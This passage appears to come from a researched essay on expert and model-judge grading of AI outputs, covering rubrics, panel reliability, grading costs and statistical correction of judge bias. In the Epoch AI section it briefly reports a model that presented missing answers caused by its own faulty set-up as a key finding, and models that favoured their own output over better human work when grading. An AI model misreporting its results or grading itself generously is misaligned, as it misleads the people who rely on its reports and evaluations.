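If a grader averages the criteria, many small merits can outweigh one serious fault. Zheng, Li and colleagues used their physicians' result to set a threshold. An answer that meets s of the 30 criteria scores max(0, s − 9) / 21. Meeting 9 or fewer earns nothing, meeting 20 earns 11/21, or 52%, and meeting all 30 earns 100%. GPT-5.2, the best model in the study, averaged 52.1% of the criteria but scored only 32.9% under this rule. The threshold penalises answers that meet only a few scattered criteria, but it doesn't account for severity. A missed drug interaction still lowers the score as much as a missed reminder to book a follow-up appointment. The team leaves weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

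In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) capped scores for serious errors. Six physicians graded AI-written second opinions on difficult hospital cases, giving 0 to 3 on each of eight criteria. An opinion with a clinically important invented fact, such as a test result that was not in the case, got 0 for factual accuracy, however clear and well organised it was. If the diagnosis or treatment plan relied on the invented fact, the corresponding criterion could score no more than 1.

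The same panel assessed each case from the standpoint of three specialties, and physicians received only cases within their own clinical domain. The organisers shuffled the outputs and hid the model names. Each opinion came in two versions, one in free prose and one in a fixed structure, and the organisers kept these apart so that physicians would score each version without comparing it with the other.

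### What a disagreement means

When two experts disagree, one may have made a mistake, the rubric may be unclear, or both may be reasonable. More graders or a second look will catch mistakes, and rewriting an unclear criterion can fix it. But if two competent people hold different standards, averaging their scores gives a result that neither thinks is right.

Experts sometimes make plain errors, and those who worked on GPQA, the set of hard science questions, later admitted to some of theirs. GDPval shows how reasonable people might differ. Claude did particularly well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so a grader who cares most about layout and one who cares most about arithmetic could disagree about which of two pieces of work is better. In medicine, Bokov and colleagues cite research on second opinions that could not always establish which physician had been right.

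ClinConsensus provides the largest body of evidence on unclear rubrics. Two groups of physicians separately graded the same answers. One group had 90 members, mostly residents, who are doctors still in specialist training. The other had 45 members and no residents. Both groups graded answers from 11 models to 250 cases, using 30 criteria per answer, which gave 82,500 decisions to compare. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro-F1, averaged 0.772 but varied a good deal depending on which model's answers they were grading.

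| Candidate | Graders in the first group | Graders in the second group | Macro-F1 between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16 | 31 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 21 | 0.812 |
| Baichuan M3 | 15 | 26 | 0.791 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 4 | 0.766 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 9 | 0.715 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 5 | 0.706 |

The low averages came from a minority of cases on which the groups disagreed badly. For Claude and Kimi, macro-F1 fell below 0.6 in more than 28% of cases, compared with about 6% for the models with the highest agreement. Zheng, Li and colleagues found that these cases often involved answers that were broadly plausible but left something important unsaid, such as when to seek emergency care or which patients should avoid a drug. Physicians disagreed about whether to credit the implied point. The rubric was at fault, because it could have stated whether implied points count.

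The number of graders may also explain part of the pattern. In the second group, 21 to 31 physicians graded each of the four models with the highest agreement, while no more than 12 graded any of the other seven. When only four or five people grade all of a model's answers, one unusually strict grader can affect a large share of the verdicts. The study was not designed to separate this effect from that of borderline answers.

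ClinConsensus also shows that judges can have similar agreement figures but differ widely in strictness. The two groups marked 51.0% and 54.3% of criteria as met, while GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, marked only 36.9%. Yet its average macro-F1 against the two groups was 0.759, close to the 0.772 between the groups. Macro-F1 alone would suggest that GPT-5.1 could replace either group, but doing so would lower the reported scores by about 15 points.

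Organisers can often tell which kind of disagreement they have from where it occurs. If a grader scores the same answer twice and gives different verdicts, at least one is a mistake. If most of the disputes are about one criterion, its wording is probably the problem. If the same two graders disagree on many criteria, they probably have different standards.

### Scoring first, talking later

Most panels collect scores before members talk to each other. Discussion afterwards corrects oversights well, since a grader who missed a sentence will usually change the score once someone points it out. It works less well for differences of opinion, where the more senior or confident member may simply prevail. Bokov and colleagues cite observational studies of medical teams to warn against treating group agreement as proof of correctness, and note that pressure for consensus can suppress a correct minority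 view. Organisers who keep the original scores can at least see how far the discussion moved people and in which direction.

A panel can also skip the discussion and take a majority vote. This protects against one careless grader, but it hides whether the verdict was unanimous or narrow. Some organisers drop the disputed items, as Krumdick and colleagues did in their finance study. The remaining items are cleaner and easier than the work the panel was meant to judge. Panels usually average scores given on a scale.

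### How much a larger panel helps

The benefit of averaging depends on how closely the members already agree. Let r be the correlation between two members' scores over a set of answers. Each score combines something that the members share, which accounts for a fraction r of the variation, and something peculiar to the individual, which accounts for the other 1 − r. Averaging k members leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variation in the individual part by k. The shared part's fraction then becomes r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which rearranges into the Spearman-Brown formula:

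r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

The result, r_k, is the reliability of the panel's average, meaning its predicted correlation with the average of another panel of the same size drawn from the same pool of experts. With r = 0.5 and five members, r_k is 2.5 / 3, or about 0.83.

| Correlation between two members | 1 member | 3 members | 5 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
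| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The first few members help most. When the correlation between members' scores (r) is 0.5, going from one member to three raises the panel's reliability by 0.25, while going from five to ten raises it by only 0.08. A clearer rubric can help more than extra people because it raises r. Three members whose scores correlate at 0.7 are more reliable than ten whose scores correlate at 0.3.

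The formula applies to scores that a panel can average. For choices between two options, majority voting has a similar effect. If three experts are each right 82% of the time, as in the GDPval calculation, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 92% of the time.

But averaging cannot remove an error that all the members share. Suppose that half the variation in each grader's scores is individual noise, 30% reflects the real quality of the answers, and 20% reflects a liking for long answers that every grader has. The two shared parts add up to r = 0.5, so a panel of five still has a reliability of 0.83. Real quality accounts for 30% of the variation in one grader's scores and 50% of the variation in the panel's average. However many such graders the organisers add, it can never exceed 60%, because the liking for length does not average out. Nothing in the scores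 themselves would reveal the problem, since the graders agree with each other about length just as they do about quality. (Panels of model judges face the same limit.)

### Applying an employer's standard: Epoch AI

Graders can also apply a standard that an organisation already uses for its staff. For the Automation Reports of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, employees choose tasks from their own work and grade the models' attempts by hand, asking whether they would accept the result from a colleague. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had roughly the information a new hire would get, its own workspace and Google account, one attempt at each task, and no human help.

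Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that their work met 65% of the rubric items Epoch would use to assess an employee, and that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. A score of 65% is a failure by that standard, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also be less than two-thirds of the way to doing the job, since the items they met may have been the easier ones.

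One of the failures shows why it helps to have graders who do this kind of work themselves. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader of the write-up might well have believed this, but someone who runs such experiments would suspect the set-up as soon as they saw so many empty runs.

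The November round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models met the contractor standard when analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

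The models also showed self-preference, preferring their own output to better human work. If Epoch had let them do the grading, it might have concluded that they were ready to take over tasks on which its staff had given them failing grades.

Epoch's method has its own weaknesses. The same organisation chose the tasks, set the standard and gave the grades, and the graders were judging whether AI could do their own jobs. An Epoch designer's idea of a clean chart is partly house style, which another employer might not share. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. That makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but it can leave a model's successes out of the average. The scores are good evidence about whether AI can do these tasks at Epoch, but weaker evidence about office work in general.

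### Who chooses the experts

An expert panel depends on picking the right people, which is hard for an organiser who cannot judge the work. The organiser has to rely on credentials, past employers or recommendations from others in the field. A quiz is a more direct test, but someone who already knows the answers has to write it. GDPval's requirements favour people whose employers promoted them, and its experts' past employers include Goldman Sachs, Apple and the US Department of Defense. Selecting experts this way seems reasonable for judging whether work meets a professional standard, but it would be less suitable for judging an unorthodox idea that established professionals tend to dismiss.

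The choice of experts can also change a model judge's score. *ClinConsensus* trained a small model on physicians' verdicts, and its macro-F1 was 0.844 against the group made up mostly of residents and 0.808 against the senior group. A developer free to choose between the groups could report either figure. The organisers also often have a stake in the results. OpenAI and Alibaba both ran tests that included their own models, although a competitor's model came first in *GDPval* and *ClinConsensus*.

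For new research, there may be almost nobody qualified to grade an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recruited the only people who had already worked through the same problem. They found two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public, and gave an AI agent the research question behind each. The agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional computing credits, and full web access, but it could not look up the findings because they were not online. The researchers who wrote the original papers, after months of work on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's papers as they would for a conference. They rejected both, although the agent had done all the engineering.

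Few outsiders could have given a verdict this well informed. But an author who has spent months on one approach may be too hard on a different one, and cannot grade blind when comparing it with their own paper. Two papers are too few to show how often this happens. A reviewer from outside the team could check the code and statistics without that attachment, but would know much less about which ideas had already failed.

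## What expert grading costs

The total cost of a panel's grades is roughly

cost = F + n × k × t × w,

where n is the number of outputs, k is the number of experts who grade each one, t is the hours one grade takes, and w is the price of an expert's hour. F is what the organiser pays before grading starts, mainly to find the experts and have them write the tasks and rubrics. Quality control adds to both parts, since a screening quiz goes into F and a second look at finished grades goes into t.

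An expert often needs about an hour for one judgment of professional work. Each comparison in GDPval took slightly more than that. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts graded six models' long answers to 413 questions about running a European company. Two experts graded each answer, and each spent about five hours on the six answers to a question, or 50 minutes per answer. The experts also had to write the questions, with a checklist for each, and keep revising until a small model met no more than 60% of the checklist. This took about 30 attempts on average.

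### The price of an hour

The highest advertised rates go to senior specialists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, gives hourly rates of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. The $400 appears to be the top of a wide range. OpenTrain AI's *Civil Rights Attorney, BigLaw* (2026), a job listing for evaluating AI-written legal answers, offers $140 to $400 and requires an active US licence.

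Average pay is lower. Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies experts to AI developers, says its average is $86 an hour (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*). A Financial Times profile, summarised in Ben's Bites' *A profile of Mercor*, puts the average at $95 and the top rate for radiologists at $375. For jobs open to US residents in early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* shows a median of $90 for mathematics and science. Pay also depends heavily on the platform. In the same data, the median for law, medicine and finance was $300 on one platform and $24 on another, though the two are probably hiring different kinds of expert.

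The developer pays more than the expert receives. Sacra, an investment-research firm, estimates that 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue goes to its contractors. At that ratio, the developer pays between $143 and $167 for an hour of work that earns the expert $100.

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of large general-purpose models, according to company financial documents reported by The Information. SemiAnalysis puts the annualised revenue of Mercor and two competitors, Surge and Handshake, above $1 billion each. ForkLog reports that OpenAI alone planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on experts and on simulated workplaces for training its models, and expected this to reach $8 billion by 2030. Nobody has published how much of this money pays for grading, because the same experts also write tasks and demonstrate how to do them.

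### A rubric at $29.50 or two cents

If experts write a rubric and a model applies it, most of the experts' time moves from t into F, and the organiser pays for it only once. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) measured this cost in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, a study of Hyperscribe, which turns recorded medical consultations into entries in the patient's chart. Hyperscribe's maker, Canvas Medical, funded the study and employs or contracts several of the researchers.

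The team assembled 823 cases, 736 of them from real consultations. For each case, two clinicians separately read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different versions of the product, and picked the best and the worst. Each then wrote a weighted rubric, which a model used to score both notes three times. The team accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

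Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months and produced 3,108 accepted rubrics. That is 17.7 minutes per rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. OpenAI's o3 model wrote one rubric for each of 823 cases, at a total cost of about $14, or $0.02 per rubric.

The $29.50 is the cost per accepted rubric, but not every accepted rubric was used. The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,108 passed the test (the paper's summary of the dataset gives 3,060). The final evaluation used 1,646, two per case, so the full $91,900 of clinicians' time comes to about $56 per rubric used. The cost per note is still low. The team tested seven versions of Hyperscribe, with 10 notes per case for each version, or 57,610 notes in total, so the clinicians' time cost about $1.60 per note. Each new version tested lowers that figure.

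Shah and colleagues then used Kendall's tau to compare how the rubrics ranked the 10 notes for each case. Tau is the share of pairs of notes that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

| | First four versions | Last three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Median score of the notes | 83–84% | 94–95% |
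| Tau between two clinicians' rubrics | 0.47–0.57 | 0.38–0.43 |
| Tau between a clinician's and the model's rubric | 0.34–0.44 | 0.42–0.46 |

On the early versions, a clinician's rubric agreed more closely with another clinician's than with the model's. On the later versions, the model's rubric agreed with a clinician's as closely as a second clinician's did, or slightly more so, but this is partly because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other. Once most notes score near the maximum, small differences decide the ranking, and any two rubrics will agree less often.

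The researchers argue that this ceiling effect cannot be the whole explanation, because agreement with the model's rubrics held steady or rose. They credit improvement in the model's rubrics, which seems unlikely because o3 wrote only one rubric per case and the same 823 rubrics scored every version. The notes had changed, and may have come to differ in ways that the model's rubrics were better at detecting.

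The results support using model-written rubrics to rank notes from a product like this one, but they do not show that the two kinds of rubric are interchangeable. As Shah and colleagues point out, two rubrics can produce the same ranking while rewarding different things. Matching a second clinician is also a modest achievement here, because a tau of 0.42 means that, ignoring ties, the two rubrics order about 29% of pairs differently.

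The clinicians had already picked a best and a worst note for each case, so the team could have tested the model's rubrics more directly by checking whether they scored the best note higher. It ran that test only on the clinicians' rubrics. Shah and colleagues recommend combining cheap model-written rubrics for routine checks with enough clinician-written ones to verify them against.

### A budget for measuring one model

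Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model's work meets a professional standard. The number of outputs to grade is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²,

where p is the pass rate, E is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The developer does not know p in advance, so the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of 3 percentage points, n is 0.9604 / 0.0009, or about 1,070. The table assumes that each grade takes one hour and costs $100.

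| What the developer wants | Outputs | One grader each | Three graders each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate to within 3 points | 1,070 | $107,000 | $321,000 |
| Pass rate to within 1.5 points | 4,270 | $427,000 | $1.28 million |
| Grades for training | 1,000,000 | $100 million | $300 million |

These figures leave out F and are based on a full price of $100 an hour. If the expert receives $100 an hour and the supplier takes a share like Mercor's, the $107,000 becomes $153,000 to $178,000.

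Halving the margin of error quadruples the cost. Adding graders per output doesn't reduce the margin, because it comes from sampling only some of the model's possible outputs. If the developer instead spent the $321,000 on 3,210 outputs with one grader each, the margin would shrink to 1.7 points.

That would often be a mistake, because the formula assumes the verdicts are correct. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 90% and graders are right 82% of the time on good and bad work alike, as in the GDPval calculation. A single grader would pass about 76% of the outputs, and grading more outputs would not bring that figure closer to 90%. A majority of three graders would pass about 83%. A margin of 3 points is misleading when grading errors shift the result this much, and a developer might do better to grade fewer outputs more carefully.

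Finding out which of two models is better can take far fewer grades than measuring either one precisely. When every model answers the same questions, an unusually hard question lowers all their scores, so it affects the comparison less. Arnal and colleagues drew smaller samples from their 413 questions and found that about 100 to 150 were enough to separate each model from the next in their ranking. They could have reached the same ranking with roughly a third of the grading hours. Two versions of one model would probably score closer together, so separating them would take more questions.

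### A budget for training

Training could plausibly require a million grades, since a model may produce many answers to each of thousands of tasks. If each grade took an hour and cost $100, the total would be $100 million, a tenth of what OpenAI reportedly planned to spend on experts and training environments in 2025. Time would be an even bigger obstacle, since Shah's 20 clinicians would have needed about 450 years to work a million hours at the rate they worked on the study.

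The model also changes during training. Expert grades of its answers from the first week are of little use for judging the answers it produces a month later, so the developer would have to keep paying for new grades. A rubric is written for the task, so it still applies when the answers change.

This is why panels usually write rubrics and leave most of the grading to a model. Ten thousand rubrics at $29.50 would cost $295,000, and a model could use each one to grade 100 answers, for a million grades in all. Having experts audit 1,070 of those grades at $100 each would bring the total to about $402,000, plus the cost of running the judge. Shah's rubrics covered short stretches of conversation, typically around 400 words, and a rubric for a legal brief or a financial model would take longer. Even at ten times the price per rubric, the total would be about $3 million.

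A developer can also calibrate the judge by adjusting it until its scores match expert grades on a sample of outputs. PrecepTron's gain on diagnostic reasoning came from only 93 scored responses. A developer can further reduce the number of expert grades needed by using a small set of them to correct the judge's results statistically.

### Scarce specialists and slow panels

Higher pay attracts more existing specialists but cannot quickly produce new ones. According to ForkLog, student-level knowledge was enough for early training work, but AI developers now recruit professionals from organisations such as NASA. Palazzolo's *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* describes the difficulty this creates for developers who rely on experts to teach their models. As models improve, fewer people can find faults in their work, and those people usually have other jobs.

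Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) mentions a children's doctor in San Francisco who does this work for 10 hours a week. Ten experts working those hours would need almost 11 weeks to grade the 1,070 outputs in the budget once, and 32 weeks to grade them three times. Suppliers try to recruit faster. Mercor's *Radiology Expert is no longer accepting applications* sends physicians to a standing list that the company draws from when a project begins. Hiring more experts would also speed up grading, but each would grade fewer outputs, and the organiser would have more people to screen and train.

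An 11-week evaluation could easily finish after the model it tests is out of date, because developers release new models faster than that. Anthropic's leading model went from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 between Epoch AI's October and November rounds.

### A panel that cannot meet again

The experts in *EuroExec* spent more than 4,000 hours on six models, the best of which, Claude Fable 5, met the passing standard on 56.9% of the questions. Adding one new model would take the same panel about 690 hours. But Arnal and colleagues warn that they will gradually lose access to these experts, and that a different panel would give different results. A new panel would have to regrade at least some of the old answers to show how its standard compares with the old one, so testing one new model would also require regrading several others.

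The human comparison would be just as hard to repeat. For 33 questions, the question's author also wrote an ideal answer, which other experts graded without knowing who had produced it. These answers passed 92.4% of the time, but that probably overstates the experts' lead, because each author had also written the checklist and knew what the graders would look for. Graders also ranked the human answer above all six models' answers 74% of the time, which is better evidence of the experts' lead.

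A model judge is always available, so Arnal and colleagues had DeepSeek v4-Pro grade all the answers with the same rubric and checklist. Rubric scores run from 1 to 5, and checklist scores are the percentage of items met.

| Candidate | Rubric, experts | Rubric, DeepSeek | Checklist, experts | Checklist, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
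| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

DeepSeek ranked the six models in the same order as the experts on both measures. On individual questions, its rankings agreed with a single expert's at a tau of 0.47 to 0.51, compared with only 0.34 to 0.43 between two experts. This may be because DeepSeek's verdicts contain less random error than one expert's. Its agreement rose to between 0.54 and 0.55 when Arnal and colleagues compared it with the average of the experts, as one would expect if averaging removed some of their noise. They call DeepSeek's higher agreement with single experts an artefact of its scores being more spread out, but this is less likely because tau depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching the scores does not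 change.

Arnal and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that no automatic method matches human graders on this kind of work. A developer who wanted only to rank these six models could have used DeepSeek and saved the 4,000 hours. But DeepSeek's scores would have misled anyone who wanted to know how good the models were, because it exaggerated the differences in rubric scores and was too strict on the checklist, by 1 point for the best model and more than 10 for the worst. As with the medical judges, no fixed correction would remove these errors, and nobody would have known about them without the experts' grades.

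## Using a few expert grades to correct many machine grades

A developer can design an evaluation to include a comparison like the one *EuroExec* made between DeepSeek and the experts. The model judge grades every output, and experts grade a random sample of them. The developer uses the sample to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts that error from the judge's result. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*.

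Suppose a judge grades 11,000 answers and experts also grade 1,000 of them, drawn at random. The judge accepts 91.5% of the 10,000 answers that only it has graded. Of the 1,000 shared answers it accepts 91.2%, while the experts accept 89.6%, so it is 1.6 points too generous. The corrected estimate is 91.5 − 1.6, or 89.9%. In general,

estimate = (1/N) Σ mᵢ + (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − mⱼ).

The first term is the judge's average verdict (1 for accept, 0 for reject) on the N outputs that only the judge graded. The second is the average difference between the experts' verdict e and the judge's verdict m on the n outputs in the sample.

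The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Call the candidate's true score b and the judge's average error B. Over many repetitions, the first term averages b + B and the second averages b − (b + B) = −B, so their sum averages b. This works only if the sample is random. If the experts grade the answers that look suspicious or are quick to read, they measure the judge's error on those answers and not on the rest. The "true" score here is the score the experts would have given if they had graded every answer, so any mistake the experts share stays in the estimate.

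### How much weight to give the judge

The formula above gives an unbiased estimate, but that estimate can be noisier than one based on the expert grades alone. Suppose a candidate is right 90% of the time, and a judge accepts 95% of its right answers and rejects 40% of its wrong ones. With 1,000 expert grades alone, the margin of error is 1.9 points. When the formula combines those grades with unlimited machine grades, the margin is 2.0 points. It is slightly larger because the differences between the judge's verdicts and the experts' vary more than the experts' verdicts do on their own.

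The remedy is to trust the judge only in part. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe a version called PPI++:

estimate = (experts' average on the sample) + λ × (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. For this judge the best value is about 0.4, which reduces the margin from 1.9 to 1.7 points. That is a small improvement for a judge that agrees with the truth 89.5% of the time. With enough data, using the best λ can't make the estimate less precise than using expert grades alone.

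### Why high agreement promises so little

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out why the return is so poor. They describe a judge by p, the share of right answers it accepts, and q, the share of wrong answers it rejects. The judge's bias is then

B = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b,

or wrong answers accepted minus right answers rejected. For the judge above, that is 0.060 − 0.045, a bias of 1.5 points in the candidate's favour.

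A judge's agreement rate depends on its total number of mistakes, while its bias depends on the difference between how often it grades too generously and how often it grades too harshly. If a judge has 90% agreement, its mistakes might cancel out, or they might all run in one direction and bias the score by 10 points. Because it could be 10 points too generous to one candidate and 10 points too harsh on another, its raw scores can reliably rank only candidates that are more than 20 points apart, without further assumptions. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that separating them this way would require agreement above 99% for every model in the comparison.

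High agreement isn't strictly necessary either. In one experiment, a judge gave the correct label only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong label at random. It still ranked the models almost perfectly, because random mistakes hurt every model alike.

A judge's real mistakes are not random, and in the worst case they reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes/no questions, gets 80 right, and grades candidates by comparing their answers with its own. Two candidates also get those 80 right. Candidate A gets 5 of the other 20 right, for a true score of 85, and candidate B gets 15 of them right, for a true score of 95. When a candidate and the judge are both wrong on a yes/no question, their answers match, so A matches the judge on 95 questions and B on only 85. The judge marks a candidate wrong wherever the candidate corrects one of its mistakes. Among candidates that get right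 everything the judge does and more, it therefore ranks the best one last.

Dorner and colleagues reproduced this on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used GPT-4's answers, which were 84% correct, to mark Claude Sonnet and a series of invented models, which they made by changing some of Claude's wrong answers to right ones. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B marked the ten models at the top of a public leaderboard. Despite being 79% accurate itself, it badly scrambled their order, though it did not fully reverse it.

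### The limit on savings

The correction fixes the bias, at the price of some expert grades. How many it saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. The judge can account for a fraction ρ² of the variation in the experts' verdicts. Only more expert grades can pin down the rest, so n expert grades combined with the judge are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

expert grades alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat this when the expert sample is random and both sets of verdicts are binary. Extra machine grades help the developer approach the limit but never move it.

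If a is the share of answers the judge accepts, the correlation follows from

ρ² = b(p − a)² / [(1 − b) · a(1 − a)].

For the judge above, a is 0.915, so ρ² is 0.9 × 0.035² / (0.1 × 0.915 × 0.085), or about 0.14. The table gives the result for this judge and three others.

| Candidate is right | Judge accepts right answers | Judge rejects wrong answers | Agreement | ρ² | 1,000 expert grades are worth at most |
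|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 0.14 | 1,165 |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.64 | 2,780 |
| 99% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 0.49 | 1,980 |
| 90% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 0.81 | 5,230 |

The judges in the top two rows have almost the same agreement rate, but the second saves about ten times as much expert work as the first. The first agrees with the experts mostly because it accepts nearly everything, so its grades are little help in identifying wrong answers. At the extreme, a judge that accepted 90% of the same candidate's answers at random would have 82% agreement, no bias and a ρ² of zero, and would save no expert work.

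The paper's main theorem applies to a judge that agrees with the truth at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the candidate is right. For such a judge, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the expert grades. The third row of the table is close to this best case. The candidate gets 10 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the judge flags all 10 errors along with 10 correct answers. This is the most useful way for a judge to make 10 mistakes, but experts still have to find out which half of the flags are real. The judge in the top row also meets the theorem's condition, but it falls far short of doubling the value of the expert grades.

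The condition will often hold for a developer's newest and most capable model. The developer then still needs at least half as many expert grades as it would without a judge. Dorner and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to any cheap grader, including crowdworkers whose majority vote is less accurate than the candidate.

### What the checks found

On MMLU, the possible saving was less than a factor of two, and in many cases much less, except when the leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It was less than two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model than itself.

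Results were somewhat better on MT-Bench, the chatbot test on which GPT-4 agreed with human graders about as often as they agreed with each other. Dorner and colleagues treated the experts' majority vote on each comparison as the truth, dropped ties, and calculated the factor by which GPT-4's verdicts could reduce the number of expert grades needed for each of six models. The factor was below two for every model, though close to two for some.

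A judge that reports its confidence gives the correction more information than one that answers only yes or no. When Llama 3.1 405B supplied probabilities, the savings in expert grades rose for every model. They slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker.

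These models are all old now, but the theorem also applies to newer ones because it depends only on how the judge compares with the candidate. A judge with enough false positives can be nearly useless at any scale. *The RAT* (2026) added GPT-4o-mini's verdicts to 200 human-annotated samples and concluded that large numbers of such labels could not replace even a modest amount of human annotation.

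### Ways round the limit

The limit rises above two when judging is easier than doing the task. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge making a fraction ε of the candidate's mistakes has a limit of 2/ε, so halving the mistakes doubles the limit to four. The judge in the last row of the table makes a fifth as many mistakes as the candidate, so its limit is ten, and it achieves about five. A judge that can run a program's tests, or compare an answer with a trusted reference, might be this accurate.

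Where plenty of expert grades already exist, a developer can also train a specialised judge. Results from PrecepTron, the judge tuned on physicians' scores, suggest that this can improve agreement cheaply, though nobody has reported how many expert grades it would save in a correction. The developer also has to keep some expert grades out of training for the correction, since a judge will look too accurate on the examples it trained on.

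The third possibility is to choose more carefully which outputs the experts grade. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They sorted outputs into ten bins by machine score, had people grade the same share of each bin, and averaged the human grades, weighting each bin by its size. They used the machine scores only to form the bins, so that the sample would not contain too many high-scoring or low-scoring outputs by chance.

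After Liu and colleagues did this, adding the best fixed correction of the kind described above reduced the average squared error by only 1% to 5% in their main comparisons. The bins and the correction mostly use the same information. For many developers the bins alone may be enough, and they are easier to explain to readers.

Sending experts mainly to the bins where their verdicts vary most can save more expert grading. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, similarly recommends collecting more human ratings for the types of output on which human and machine ratings are hardest to match. The risk is that the judge is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues found that unequal allocation sometimes increased the error, because high-confidence scores hid outputs on which people's verdicts varied a lot. They also tried learning the allocation from a small pilot round. Once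 moderated, the learned quotas beat allocation based on scores alone for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight tests on people's preferences. With these quotas, the 95% confidence intervals for the 19 systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

Dorner and colleagues checked whether a judge could beat the limit in some subjects even if it couldn't overall. The factor stayed below two in all 57 MMLU subjects when GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude, but rose above two for six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4.

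A developer might also save money by stopping expert grading as soon as the estimate looks precise enough. Ordinary confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance, so they become unreliable when the developer checks repeatedly and decides when to stop based on the results. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that remain valid under early stopping and uses machine judgments to guide which items people audit.

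### Judges with bounded error rates

All of these methods aim for an unbiased estimate, and Dorner and colleagues' limit applies only to unbiased estimates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a little bias in exchange for less noise. They first use the expert sample to work out a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates. Then, keeping the error rates within those ranges, they search for the combination of candidate score and error rates that best fits all the expert and machine grades. The ranges prevent the search from settling on implausible error rates, which can happen when there are only a few expert grades.

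The method reduced average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and treated each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%, which would otherwise take roughly 40% more expert grades. The gains were largest when expert grades were scarcest. Shen and colleagues also analysed a simplified case mathematically, in which the error rates are fixed at slightly wrong values. In that case the bias remains however much data is collected, so an unbiased method eventually becomes more accurate than theirs.

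The main experiments used judges much larger than the candidates, such as Llama 3.3 70B judging Alpaca 7B. These experiments provide little evidence about judges grading candidates as strong as themselves, where it is hardest to reduce the number of expert grades needed.

### Reusing old expert grades

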